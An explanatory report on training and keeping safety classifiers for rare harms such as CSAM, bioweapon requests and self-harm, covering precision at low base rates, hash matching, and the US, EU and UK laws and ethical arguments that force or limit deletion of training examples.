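# Keeping detectors of rare harms reliable when their training examples must be deleted

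## What is a rare-harm detector, and why does it depend on so few examples?

A rare-harm detector is software that checks images or text for a serious harm found in only a tiny share of them. Social media platforms, file-hosting services and providers of AI chatbots run these detectors on what users upload or type. One target is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Chatbot providers also have reason to screen for requests for help with biological weapons and for signs that a person may harm themselves.

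Many of these detectors are classifiers, which are statistical models trained on labelled examples to separate harmful items from harmless ones. Harmless examples are easy to find, but positive examples, which are real items labelled as showing the harm, are scarce. Whoever holds the positive examples may also have to delete them because of a law, a promise to users or a duty to victims. People may therefore still depend on a detector after its positive examples have been deleted.

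### How a classifier is built

Building a detector starts with defining the harm and collecting items to sort. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) describes a dataset of 19,266 images at NASK-Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline that takes reports of illegal material from internet users. The hotline's analysts sorted the images into ten categories, including adult pornography, several kinds of CSAM and neutral pictures. For 7,688 images, they also marked the visible people and body parts, with notes on age and sex. Marking takes much longer than sorting, so most images were only sorted. Even the hotline had few examples of some kinds. One category of CSAM contained fewer than 50 images, and boys made up about 3% of the people marked, compared with 45% for girls. The researchers trained on three broader categories of their own.

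Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Gutfeter and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, so the networks needed the hotline's images only to learn the difference between sexual activity, sexual posing and neutral content. The penalty for wrong answers gave equal weight to confusing explicit with non-explicit images and to choosing the wrong one of the three categories. In each of ten rounds, the researchers held back about a fifth of the images as an evaluation set and tested the model on them. An evaluation set also needs real positive examples, so testing and training draw on the same small stock.

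A trained classifier scores each new item and flags those that score above a threshold its operators choose. A lower threshold catches more of the harm but also flags more harmless material. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) states in a footnote that useful detection means tolerating some false positives.

People then review the flags, at least where the consequences are serious. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations wanting free access to classifiers for new CSAM must be able to check what the classifier flags and send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that collects them. Review capacity limits how low anyone can set the threshold. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To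 Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

The reviewers' verdicts can become new labelled examples, and the developers retrain the classifier on the enlarged collection from time to time. But an item that the detector misses doesn't reach a reviewer, so it becomes an example only if someone reports it another way.

Outsiders rarely get to inspect any of these steps. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified CSAM. They welcome the model card that OpenAI (2026) published in November for a new CSAM image classifier. The card has separate sections on definitions, data handling, duplicate removal, training, and offline and online evaluation.

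### Hash matching

Companies also find CSAM by hash matching, a simpler method that doesn't learn from examples. It computes a short digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

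Those companies can use the list without holding any abusive images, and it still works after the original images are deleted. It detects copies very well, and copies are common. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, 13.9 million were unique, so more than half were repeats. But the list can miss heavily altered copies, as Gutfeter and colleagues point out, and newly made images aren't on any list.

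A classifier has to cover that remainder, so it must generalise, which means giving the right answer on items unlike any it trained on. ROOST's free review software, Coop, therefore offers OpenAI's classifier alongside hash matching. A classifier is even more necessary for text, because two people in distress, or two people asking about a pathogen, will seldom type the same words, and a list of known messages would match almost nothing.

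Deletion also affects the two methods differently. A fingerprint can still identify copies of an image after the image is deleted, but it retains far too little of the image for training or retraining a classifier.

### Who holds the real examples

A small number of custodians, bodies that the law allows to hold CSAM, have plenty of it. They include police forces and hotlines. NCMEC had labelled more than 77.1 million files by the end of 2025, including 14.6 million that year. Not every labelled file is CSAM, but the collection is thousands of times larger than the Polish one. Almost everyone else has little or none, since possession is a crime in most of the world. Gutfeter and colleagues never saw the illegal images they trained on. They ran their models on an isolated server and got aggregate results back. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate its new classifier, according to Newsroom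 America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

When a detector misses CSAM, the image keeps circulating. NCMEC reports that one child's abuse imagery has circulated for 20 years and has appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions. If the image is new, the detector may also have missed a child who is still being abused. A false alarm means a stranger looks at a user's private pictures, and the user may lose their account or be mistakenly reported to the authorities. It also takes reviewers' time away from real cases.

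Nobody has many real requests for help with biological weapons to learn from, because very few people have ever tried to make such a weapon. No counterpart to NCMEC collects these requests, so most of the real examples are in AI companies' logs. Outsiders do not know how many there are, and the companies may not either, since a student, a vaccine researcher, a novelist and an attacker may all ask about growing a pathogen in the same words. Missing one attacker's request could, at worst, contribute to mass deaths. A false alarm usually does much less harm, such as a refused answer or a suspended account, but the people affected are the biologists and doctors who have the best reasons to ask.

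Self-harm is the least rare of the three, and the only one with a published estimate of its share of traffic. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If the October rate still held, 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people a week. The rate is now more than a year old but remains the standard reference. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published in September, still used it for an estimate of more than a million.

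The chatbot companies hold many of these conversations, but in a form that is hard to turn into labelled examples. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but that nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. Academic researchers worked from other sources, and a chat with an AI system may not resemble any of them. In *Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2019) list questionnaires, health records, suicide notes and online posts, and complain that few benchmarks existed.

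A single example can span several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risk that becomes visible only across conversations that are each harmless alone. To catch it, the company has a model write short factual notes on earlier warning signs and keeps the notes for a limited time. The method covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may explore biology later. When the evidence is spread across conversations, deleting an old one can make a clear positive example ambiguous.

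Missing a sign of suicidal intent can lead to a death. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody knows whether an alert would have saved her, but only ChatGPT was in a position to raise one. A false alarm intrudes on someone who was writing fiction, grieving or doing coursework, and may lead them to stop confiding. Privacy also affects what happens after a correct flag. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that the company was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

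Problems outside the classifier can also cause missed alerts. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without triggering any parental alerts. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. If OpenAI is right, the tests exposed a gap in the system around the classifier and provide little evidence about the classifier itself.

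### Why rarity makes false alarms so costly

Suppose a company checks 10 million messages, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all checked content that is harmful, is 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%. The company's detector has a recall of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of the harmful messages. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
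|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The detector catches 90 harmful messages and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 90 out of roughly 10,090, or about 0.9%. A reviewer would read more than a hundred flagged messages for each real one. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

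precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

To reach 50% precision, the detector can raise no more false alarms than correct detections. That allows at most 90 false alarms among 9,999,900 harmless messages, a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, which is more than a hundred times lower than the detector's original rate. Raising recall to 100% instead would only increase precision from 0.9% to 1%.

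The same detector is much more precise on a more common harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages involve suicidal thoughts or intent, which would be 5,000 in 10 million. The detector would catch 4,500 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of 31%. But a company that estimated prevalence by counting flagged messages would get 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate. This is one reason to take seriously OpenAI's warning that small differences in how it measures such rare events can significantly change the numbers it reports.

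Distinguishing precision from recall also helps in reading the results that developers publish. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's estimate that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. That would roughly double precision and leave recall about the same. Reviewers would benefit, but the estimate is consistent with precision rising from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. One early partner, fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision for the highest scores only. Another, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall for one kind of material. Because these two figures measure different things on different sets of cases, they can't be combined into an overall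 assessment of the detector.

Accuracy figures in research also depend on how common the target images are in the test collection. The best model that Gutfeter and colleagues trained sorted explicit from non-explicit images with 90.17% accuracy, on a collection in which 64% of the images were explicit. On a platform where one upload in 100,000 is abusive, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. NCMEC's totals do not show how common abusive uploads are, because they count what companies reported and leave out the harmless files those companies checked.

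The examples are also hard to replace because the harm is rare. In the company with 10 million messages, a team that labelled messages at random would have to read 100,000 of them, on average, to find one positive example. Teams instead rely on user reports, keyword searches and flags from older detectors, so they mostly collect the kinds of harm that somebody already knew how to find. Deleting 50 harmful messages would remove half of the company's positive examples, whereas deleting 50 harmless ones would change nothing. An evaluation set drawn from the remaining half would give only a rough estimate of recall.

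### What deletion can do to a detector

Sometimes a company deletes the training images or messages but keeps the trained model. The model's parameters don't change, so the detector flags the same items as before. Problems arise later because the developers can no longer retrain on the old examples, correct a label that turns out to be wrong, or test a successor on the same items. The material also changes over time. NCMEC has categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM since it began tracking them in 2023, and a detector trained before then may have seen nothing like them.

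In other cases the company retrains the model without the deleted examples, either because it has to or because it needs a new version anyway. The deletion can then change the detector's answers, and how much depends on what remains. Gutfeter and colleagues found many near-duplicates in the hotline's collection, often the same people in different clothes or successive frames of one video. A detector could probably lose some of those with little effect, but it could less easily do without images from the category that has fewer than 50.

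A duty to delete may also extend to the trained model, because it still holds information from the examples. The company must then either destroy the detector and go without one until a replacement is ready, or change it so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples, which is called machine unlearning. A model for a common category of content can lose a few hundred examples and still have thousands of similar ones, but for a rare harm those few hundred may be nearly all the positive examples the detector ever had.

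## What requires the examples to be deleted?

The reasons for deleting positive examples depend mostly on the harm. Criminal law bans almost everyone from holding CSAM. Privacy law covers information about identifiable people, which includes most conversations about self-harm. No law deals specifically with stored requests for help with biological weapons, but privacy law, contracts and the fear of a leak can each lead a company to delete them.

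| Source of the duty | Whom it binds | When the examples must go |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on possessing CSAM | Everyone except a few exempt bodies | As soon as the holder knows what the material is |
| EU regulation on voluntary scanning | Email and messaging providers that scan private messages | When no permitted purpose remains, and after 12 months at the latest |
| EU right to erasure | Organisations that handle personal data of people in the EU | Without undue delay once a legal ground applies |
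| US children's privacy rule | Online services that collect data from children under 13 | When the original purpose ends, or when a parent asks |
| Promises and contracts | The company that made them | On the date it promised |

### Possession of CSAM

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM, whatever the holder's reasons, so a developer who collects abuse images to train a detector has no more right to them than anyone else. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) reproduces a narrow defence for a person who had fewer than three items and acted promptly and in good faith to destroy them or report them to law enforcement, without keeping a copy or showing one to anybody else. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2252A* summarises the same limit in a closely related section of the code. Two images are too few to train a classifier, and a developer who kept them for that purpose would lose the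 defence.

Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing, in which a company tries to make its own model misbehave, from its possession law. But a state exemption can't protect a company from stricter federal law. The article quotes the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, who sees companies in an uncomfortable position because they may sincerely want safer models but face legal risk when they test for this harm.

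In the European Union, the ban comes from national laws that must meet a common minimum standard. *Obligations of Online Service Providers to Fight Against Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Lannier, 2026) explains that a 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally acquiring or possessing the material and knowingly obtaining access to it online. A directive binds governments, which then write the offences that apply to people and companies. Those offences vary because member states may set their own rules on some private uses and on the age of sexual consent, and they word the acts differently. A team with staff in several countries must comply with the law in each one.

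A replacement for the 2011 directive is close. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, welcomed a political agreement on it in June (IWF, 2026). The new text would require every member state to criminalise designing, adapting or supplying AI systems built to generate CSAM. A European Parliament committee had approved the agreement by 4 November, according to the legislative tracker BILL (2026), but the text was not yet final.

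In England and Wales, possessing an indecent photograph of a child is an offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988. The courts treat downloading such an image as making one, which is a more serious offence. Copying a file into a training folder could therefore also count as making an image.

Developers can't avoid the problem by generating substitute examples either. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk when users produce CSAM with a model they provided. The risk depends partly on the kind of image, the provider's moderation policies and the model's purpose.

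### Two datasets that contained CSAM

Because these offences depend on knowledge, someone can hold abuse images for years before the duty to destroy them becomes clear. Developers of nudity detectors learned this from NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images taken from social media, image hosts and adult pornography sites. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, the collection was used to train a classifier that detects nudity. Anyone could download it from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, from June 2019.

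The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's national tipline, compared the collection's images with known abuse material and then checked them by hand. Its 2025 announcement, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, reports nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material involving minors, about one image in a thousand. More than 120 of them showed victims the centre could already identify, including Canadian and American survivors. The collection may contain more abuse images, since the centre did not search for material that was new to it.

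The centre also found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined closely, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. The announcement made it much harder for researchers who had used the images to claim ignorance about any copies still on their computers. Researchers who had relied on the classifier or model may never have held an image, so the question for them is whether a duty to delete extends to the trained model.

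The centre sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, and the images it had identified are no longer available there. But the notice couldn't delete the copies that people had downloaded during the previous six years. Each holder must delete their own, and many may not know they need to.

LAION-5B was far larger, and its structure made deletion harder still. It contained about 5 billion image-caption pairs, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) searched it in four ways. Cryptographic hashes found exact copies of known abuse images, and perceptual hashes found resized or slightly altered copies. A nearest-neighbour search looked for images with similar content, and classifiers scored images for signs of abuse. The search found many hundreds of known abuse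 images and many new candidates, which outside organisations verified. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which helped check the results, puts the total at over a thousand.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that LAION's curators took the dataset down in December 2023 and released a version without the links to the detected images in August 2024. The dataset contained only web addresses and captions, and users downloaded the images themselves, so correcting the central list did not remove the copies they had already made. Other lists may also share entries with the dataset. DataComp CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, draws on the same web archive and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2 million times by the time Hong and colleagues wrote.

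In both cases, investigators could identify much of the material by hash matching. Dataset holders can use the same method to find and delete known abuse images without looking at them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection recommends that dataset holders work with organisations that can verify images, and that research ethics boards ask where a project's data came from.

### What EU messaging providers may store

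Criminal law isn't the only limit on companies that find CSAM on their own services. In December 2020, EU rules on the confidentiality of communications began to cover webmail and messaging apps. Some providers were already scanning private messages for child sexual abuse voluntarily, and they needed an exception to continue. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2021) created one, on conditions. Once a scan has identified suspected abuse, Article 3 allows the provider to store the data for only five purposes:

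- reporting the suspected abuse to the authorities or to an organisation such as a hotline
- blocking the user's account, or suspending or ending the service
- creating a hash of material that the provider has reliably identified as CSAM
- letting the user challenge the decision
- answering lawful requests from police and judicial authorities.

The list doesn't include training or testing a classifier. A provider may therefore hash an image, but may not keep the image to train a classifier to detect similar abuse.

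The provider must delete the data when none of the five purposes strictly requires it any longer, and in any case within 12 months of identifying the suspected abuse. If a provider identifies an image on 1 September 2026, it must delete the image by 1 September 2027 at the latest. If it has finished the report, the hash and the user's appeal by November 2026, and the police have asked for nothing more, it must delete the image in November.

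The preamble to the regulation also calls for providers to delete the data they processed for a scan immediately if the scan finds nothing suspicious, though the user's message can stay in the mailbox. By the same logic, a provider should delete an image that a reviewer clears as a false alarm once any complaint about it is settled. Cleared images are useful training examples because they are the harmless images that look most like abuse, so a provider that follows the rule can lose these as well as its positive examples.

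The regulation mentions classifiers as a scanning tool but does not mention training them. A provider might argue that it can train one during the months when it lawfully holds the images, because Article 3 permits processing that is strictly necessary for using detection technology, and a classifier must be trained before it can be used. That argument is hard to sustain because the clause on storage allows the data to be stored "solely" for the five purposes.

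The regulation also requires providers to limit detection errors as far as possible and to publish the number and proportion of false positives every year. Providers can count each false alarm when a reviewer clears it, then delete the item. Recall is much harder to monitor because the five purposes do not allow them to keep an evaluation set. The annual reports do not have to estimate how much abuse the scan missed.

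These limits cover only private communications, so they don't apply to images in public posts, although the possession laws do. They probably don't cover conversations with a chatbot either, since those don't connect one person with another. The exception permits messaging providers to scan private messages only for child sexual abuse, not for suicidal intent or weapons plans.

### The lapse and renewal in 2026

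The 2021 regulation was temporary and, after one extension, was due to expire on 3 April 2026. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported that talks on extending it for two more years broke down on 16 March. Parliament rejected the extension ten days later, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, and the exception lapsed on schedule. For almost four months, providers had no EU exception that allowed them to scan private messages, so they could not rely on one to find new examples there.

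Parliament then backed a narrower version, voting on 9 July to exclude messages protected by end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). EU governments accepted the change on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining (Council of the European Union, *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26*, 2026). The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, appeared in the Official Journal on 28 July, took effect three days later and applies until 3 April 2028.

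The European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) is a new regulation, so lawmakers could have changed the storage rules, but it keeps the same five purposes and 12-month limit. The only edits to those clauses change "purpose" to "purposes". Training a classifier is still not one of the five purposes.

However, the encryption clause reduces the supply of new examples because it excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". France approved the law but objected in a written statement that this wording was very broad. In May 2022, the European Commission first proposed permanent rules to replace the exception, and lawmakers are still negotiating them.

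### The right to erasure and health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to examples of all three harms whenever they relate to an identifiable person, such as the user who typed a message or the child shown in an image. It binds organisations established in the EU and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

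Article 17(1) gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

- the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for
- the person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis
- the person objects, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue
- the organisation processed the data unlawfully
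- another law requires erasure
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months in complex cases. Article 17 also requires the organisation to act without waiting for a request when it knows that a ground for deletion applies. The article also contains exceptions.

The GDPR usually gives self-harm text extra protection, because it treats data about a person's physical or mental health as a special category. Organisations may process such data only if they meet one of a short list of conditions, such as getting the person's explicit consent. If a company relied on that consent to train a detector on users' conversations, a user who withdrew it could normally require the company to erase their conversation.

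A message can count as health data without mentioning a diagnosis. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines were health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, a message that probably describes its author's suicidal thoughts is likely to qualify, even though it might be fiction. The uncertainty that makes such a message hard to label therefore doesn't remove its legal protection.

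A company can avoid these rules by making the text truly anonymous, because the GDPR covers only information about identifiable people. That is difficult with the messages a self-harm detector needs. A person in crisis may mention a school, a medicine, a recent death and the name of a former partner, and the combination can identify them even after the company removes their own name. Removing all of those details might also remove the evidence that the risk was serious. Automatic methods also fail often at scale. For images, Hong and colleagues estimate that the face-blurring tool for CommonPool missed at least 100 million images of real human faces.

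Individuals can also struggle to get a deletion request accepted. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of LAION's developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset held only links. And people can only make a request if they know that a dataset contains their data.

Erasure requests will remove some kinds of examples more often than others. People may be especially likely to delete a conversation about suicide, or one they fear could get them into trouble, so the remaining collection could contain too few of the clearest cases.

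### Children's data in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but a federal rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects the data of children under 13. It applies to online services aimed at those children and to other services that know they are collecting a child's data. A service may keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose it collected them for, and parents can ask for earlier deletion.

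The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, tightened it in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. The amended rule bans companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. Each service must also publish a policy that explains why it needs to keep the data and when it will delete it. Companies now generally need separate consent from a parent to share a child's data with another company to train AI.

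In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, partly to improve speech recognition. Children speak differently from adults, so this rare data was valuable for training Alexa to understand them. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million to settle. Three FTC commissioners wrote that a company's wish to improve its algorithms does not override a legal ban on keeping data indefinitely.

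A developer of a self-harm detector could make a similar argument with a better motive, since children also describe distress differently from adults. But the rule limits retention based on why the data was originally collected, and a service that collected a child's messages to run a homework helper didn't collect them to train a detector. COPPA doesn't give this protection to teenagers aged 13 or over, whose conversations make up much of what a teen safety system has to check.

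### Promises to users and customers

Companies also take on deletion duties voluntarily. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to remove a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days, unless security or the law required keeping it longer. A business customer may negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store the customer's prompts and outputs. A detector can still score a prompt as it passes through, but unless the contract makes an exception for safety, the provider keeps no example for a reviewer to label.

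Promises to delete data are legally enforceable. A customer can sue over a broken contract, and the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models it had trained on users' photos.

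Unlike possession laws, promises to users are written by the company, so it can reserve the right to keep flagged conversations if privacy law allows it and users are told before they start typing. The old promise normally still applies to conversations the company has already collected, even if they later prove valuable.

### Ethical reasons to delete

Even where the law permits a detector's developers to keep an example, the person in it may have a strong moral claim to have it deleted. In a survey of 150 survivors of recorded abuse that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published in 2017, about two thirds felt that the distribution of their images affected them differently from the abuse itself, because the images are permanent and the distribution never ends. A similar proportion worried about being recognised by someone who had seen the images. In *Paroline v. United States*,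 a 2014 case about compensation for one such survivor, the US Supreme Court described each viewing of the images as a repetition of the abuse. In the preamble to its 2026 regulation, the EU also recognises that sharing images harms victims again, sometimes for years.

Someone has to view the images to label them and investigate mistakes, although a computer can train a classifier on the files without displaying them. A stored collection can also leak. And a survivor may reasonably object to a company using a record of their abuse to build its product, even if no employee ever looks at it.

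Many survivors also want companies to search for these images. In December 2024, survivors sued Apple for abandoning a plan to detect known abuse material in its cloud storage. That plan relied on hash matching, which doesn't require storing abuse images, so we can't infer from support for it whether survivors would agree to have their images used to train a classifier. They may well disagree with one another, and nobody can ask victims who haven't been identified.

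For self-harm text, the nearest precedent is a dispute over Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message. In January 2022 *Politico* reported that the charity had shared conversation data with Loris.ai, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. The charity had removed identifying details, and it pointed out that texters had accepted its terms of service. Critics replied that a person in crisis can't meaningfully weigh a legal document before asking for help. Within days the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

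Crisis Text Line had also used past conversations to build software that moves the people at highest risk to the front of the queue. This drew much less anger, presumably because it served the purpose people had contacted the charity for. A chatbot company's self-harm detector falls between the two uses. It may save the life of someone like the original user, but it also protects the company from lawsuits, and the user may have come for help with an essay. The dispute suggests that removing names won't satisfy people who object to the new use itself. If they stop confiding as a result, the detector will have less to detect, so the service will have fewer chances to help.

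Stored weapons queries raise a different concern because the text itself can be dangerous. A log of serious requests may show which steps an attacker had already worked out and which wordings got past earlier filters. It may also contain the chatbot's answer, if the chatbot replied before the detector flagged the request. Labelling increases the danger because it separates the few alarming requests from thousands of harmless biology questions, which would save a thief much of the work of finding them. The company can restrict access to the files and encrypt them, but they remain a target until it deletes them.

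### The case against deletion

The main objection to deletion is that it protects people who have already suffered harm at the expense of those who may suffer it next. If an old image would help a classifier recognise a child whose abuse is still going on, destroying the image makes the classifier less likely to recognise that child, who has no say in the decision. The same applies to a person whose suicidal messages resemble a conversation that another user deleted.

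The evidence people cite for this view mostly concerns the loss of detection itself. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* states that up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse begin with providers' reports of images and videos. Before the exception lapsed in April 2026, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about how the lapse would affect investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. Both points show how much police depend on detection, but neither measures how much worse a detector becomes when its developer deletes the training images and continues scanning.

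The objection is also weaker for CSAM than it first appears, because a platform's copy is rarely the only one. The platform reports the image before deleting it, and a custodian such as NCMEC can keep it. The platform's engineers lose direct access to the image, but a better arrangement with custodians might recover much of the benefit of that access without spreading the images more widely.

Self-harm conversations have no such custodian, but the largest chatbot companies see so many of them that they can probably honour individual erasure requests with little effect on their detectors. A small crisis service, or a team working in a language with few speakers, has fewer examples, so each deletion is likely to affect its detector more.

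The objection is most persuasive for biological weapons, because a company that deletes its only record of a sophisticated attempt may be unable to replace it. But these examples would also do the most damage if stolen, so the case for keeping them depends on how much they improve the detector and how securely the company can store them.

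## When may the examples be kept?

A retention exemption is a rule that lets an organisation keep data it would otherwise have to delete. Legislators wrote most existing exemptions for police investigations, lawsuits or academic research. A company may therefore be allowed to store an example without knowing whether it can use the example to train or test a detector.

| Rule | Who may keep examples | For how long | Does it cover detectors? |
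|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting law | Online providers that have reported CSAM | One year, then longer by choice | Storage yes, training unclear |
| UK testing defence | Testers authorised by a minister | Depends on regulations and conditions | Probably only filters inside image generators |
| GDPR exceptions to erasure | Any organisation that meets one | While the reason lasts | Sometimes, as research |
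| EU AI Act, Article 10(5) | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Until they have corrected the bias | Only to find and correct bias |
| EU proposal of 2022, Article 22 | Hosting and messaging providers | Normally up to 12 months | Yes, but without personal data |
| Company terms | The company that wrote them | From 30 days to several years | If the terms and privacy law allow it |

### What US providers must preserve

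An online provider in the United States that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. *Reporting requirements of providers*, section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, treats the report as a request to preserve its contents for one year. The provider must also preserve other files it can reasonably access if they may give context about the reported material or person, so the archive can include a user's lawful photos.

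Providers used to have to keep reported material for 90 days. Pfefferkorn (2023), in *Child Safety-Focused REPORT Act Passes US Senate*, wrote that NCMEC, police and providers all agreed this was too short. Tips arrived by the tens of millions, and by the time an investigator followed one up, the provider had often deleted the material. The U.S. Congress' *REPORT Act* (2024) became law on 7 May 2024 and extended the period to a year. It also lets providers keep the material longer, with no upper limit, to reduce or prevent the online sexual exploitation of children. A provider that reports an image on 1 March 2026 must keep it until 1 March 2027, and may then delete it or continue to store it for that purpose.

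A company that also scans private messages in the EU has less freedom to keep examples, because the EU regulation on voluntary scanning requires deletion within 12 months of identifying the abuse. The one-year American preservation period starts only when the company files its report. If filing takes ten days, the EU deadline falls ten days before the American period ends, and the two duties conflict for those ten days.

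Providers must store the material in a secure location and limit which employees can access it. Since May 2025, their storage must also be consistent with the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Section 2258B of the U.S. Code, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, also requires providers to permanently destroy an image if police ask. A training collection built from this material could therefore shrink at any time.

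The exemption covers only companies that run electronic communication or remote computing services, so it doesn't help a research group or software firm that runs neither. Providers may disclose reported images only to police, to NCMEC or in response to legal process, so they can't share them with such groups or with each other. The U.S. Code's *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements* allows NCMEC to send providers hashes and other technical details, but not the images themselves. Each provider therefore has only the images it found on its own service, which for a small platform may be a handful.

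### Whether US law covers training

While the REPORT Act was still a bill, NCMEC's *The REPORT Act* (2023) said it would let companies developing better detection tools keep content for longer. The statute supports this for storage. Training a detector is an obvious way to reduce online exploitation, and the clause on voluntary retention does not limit retention to police work.

But the clause only permits a provider to "preserve" the material, and does not mention using it. The same subsection requires providers to limit employees' access to what is needed to comply with its requirements, and training a detector isn't one of them. Even if nobody looked at the images during training, an engineer would have to copy them into a training system and run software on them.

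The limits on liability create a bigger problem. A provider that holds CSAM needs protection from prosecution and from lawsuits by the people in the images. Section 2258B protects it against charges and claims that arise from its "reporting or preservation responsibilities". Those responsibilities clearly include storing an image during the compulsory year. They less clearly include storing it for a third year by choice, and it is even less clear that they include training a model on it.

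A provider also loses the protection if it acts for a purpose unrelated to any responsibility or function under the reporting law. A provider that trains a detector has a good argument that this exception doesn't apply, because the REPORT Act added the prevention of exploitation to that law as a reason for keeping material. But to be protected at all, it would still have to persuade a court that training was part of reporting or preserving.

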